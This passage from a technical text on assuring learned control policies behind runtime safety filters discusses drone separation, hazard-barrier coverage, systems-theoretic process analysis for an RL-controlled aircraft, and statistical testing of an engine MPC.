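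Safety sometimes depends heavily on the learned policy. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) simulates delivery drones that keep their distance by changing speed. When satellite navigation was unreliable, filtering the policy's actions barely helped. Near-collisions fell by 90% when the policy was instead given a worst-case estimate of the other drones' positions and speeds and allowed to choose its own response. This does not contradict the theorem, because the action filter had no certified fallback. If no action met its safety condition, it chose the one that came closest. A developer who relied on the worst-case estimate design would need evidence about the policy.

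A safety layer may also leave some hazards uncovered. Rowanhill and colleagues state that their argument about eliminating hazards applies only to hazards that the filter's constraints prevent. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring the share of critical hazards that have a barrier independent of the policy. If an engine has such barriers against excessive pressure, pressure rise, speed and exhaust temperature but not against hydrogen igniting in the intake, four of the five hazards are covered and the share is 80%. The figure is a useful prompt to look for missing barriers, but it weights every hazard equally and ignores how well each barrier works.

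The learned part therefore usually needs some assurance, though much less than it would without a safety layer. The requirements for the learned part can concern the demands it places on that layer. Engineers can find these requirements with systems-theoretic process analysis, which looks for commands that are harmful when given, withheld, badly timed or continued for the wrong length of time. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, applied it to a proposed flight test of an RL-controlled aircraft behind a safety filter, and their plan still included a safety pilot. For the engine, the analysis might show that a large offset is harmless for one cycle but not for several hundred.

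Ordinary tests can check requirements like this. To show with 95% confidence that the MPC is at its pressure limit in fewer than 0.005% of cycles, the developer needs 60,000 independent cycles in which the MPC never reaches the limit. The engine completes that many in 80 minutes. Successive cycles are not independent, so the tests should cover many load patterns, fuels and temperatures. Even several hundred hours of testing would be feasible. An independent AMLAS-RL verification plan suits this task well.
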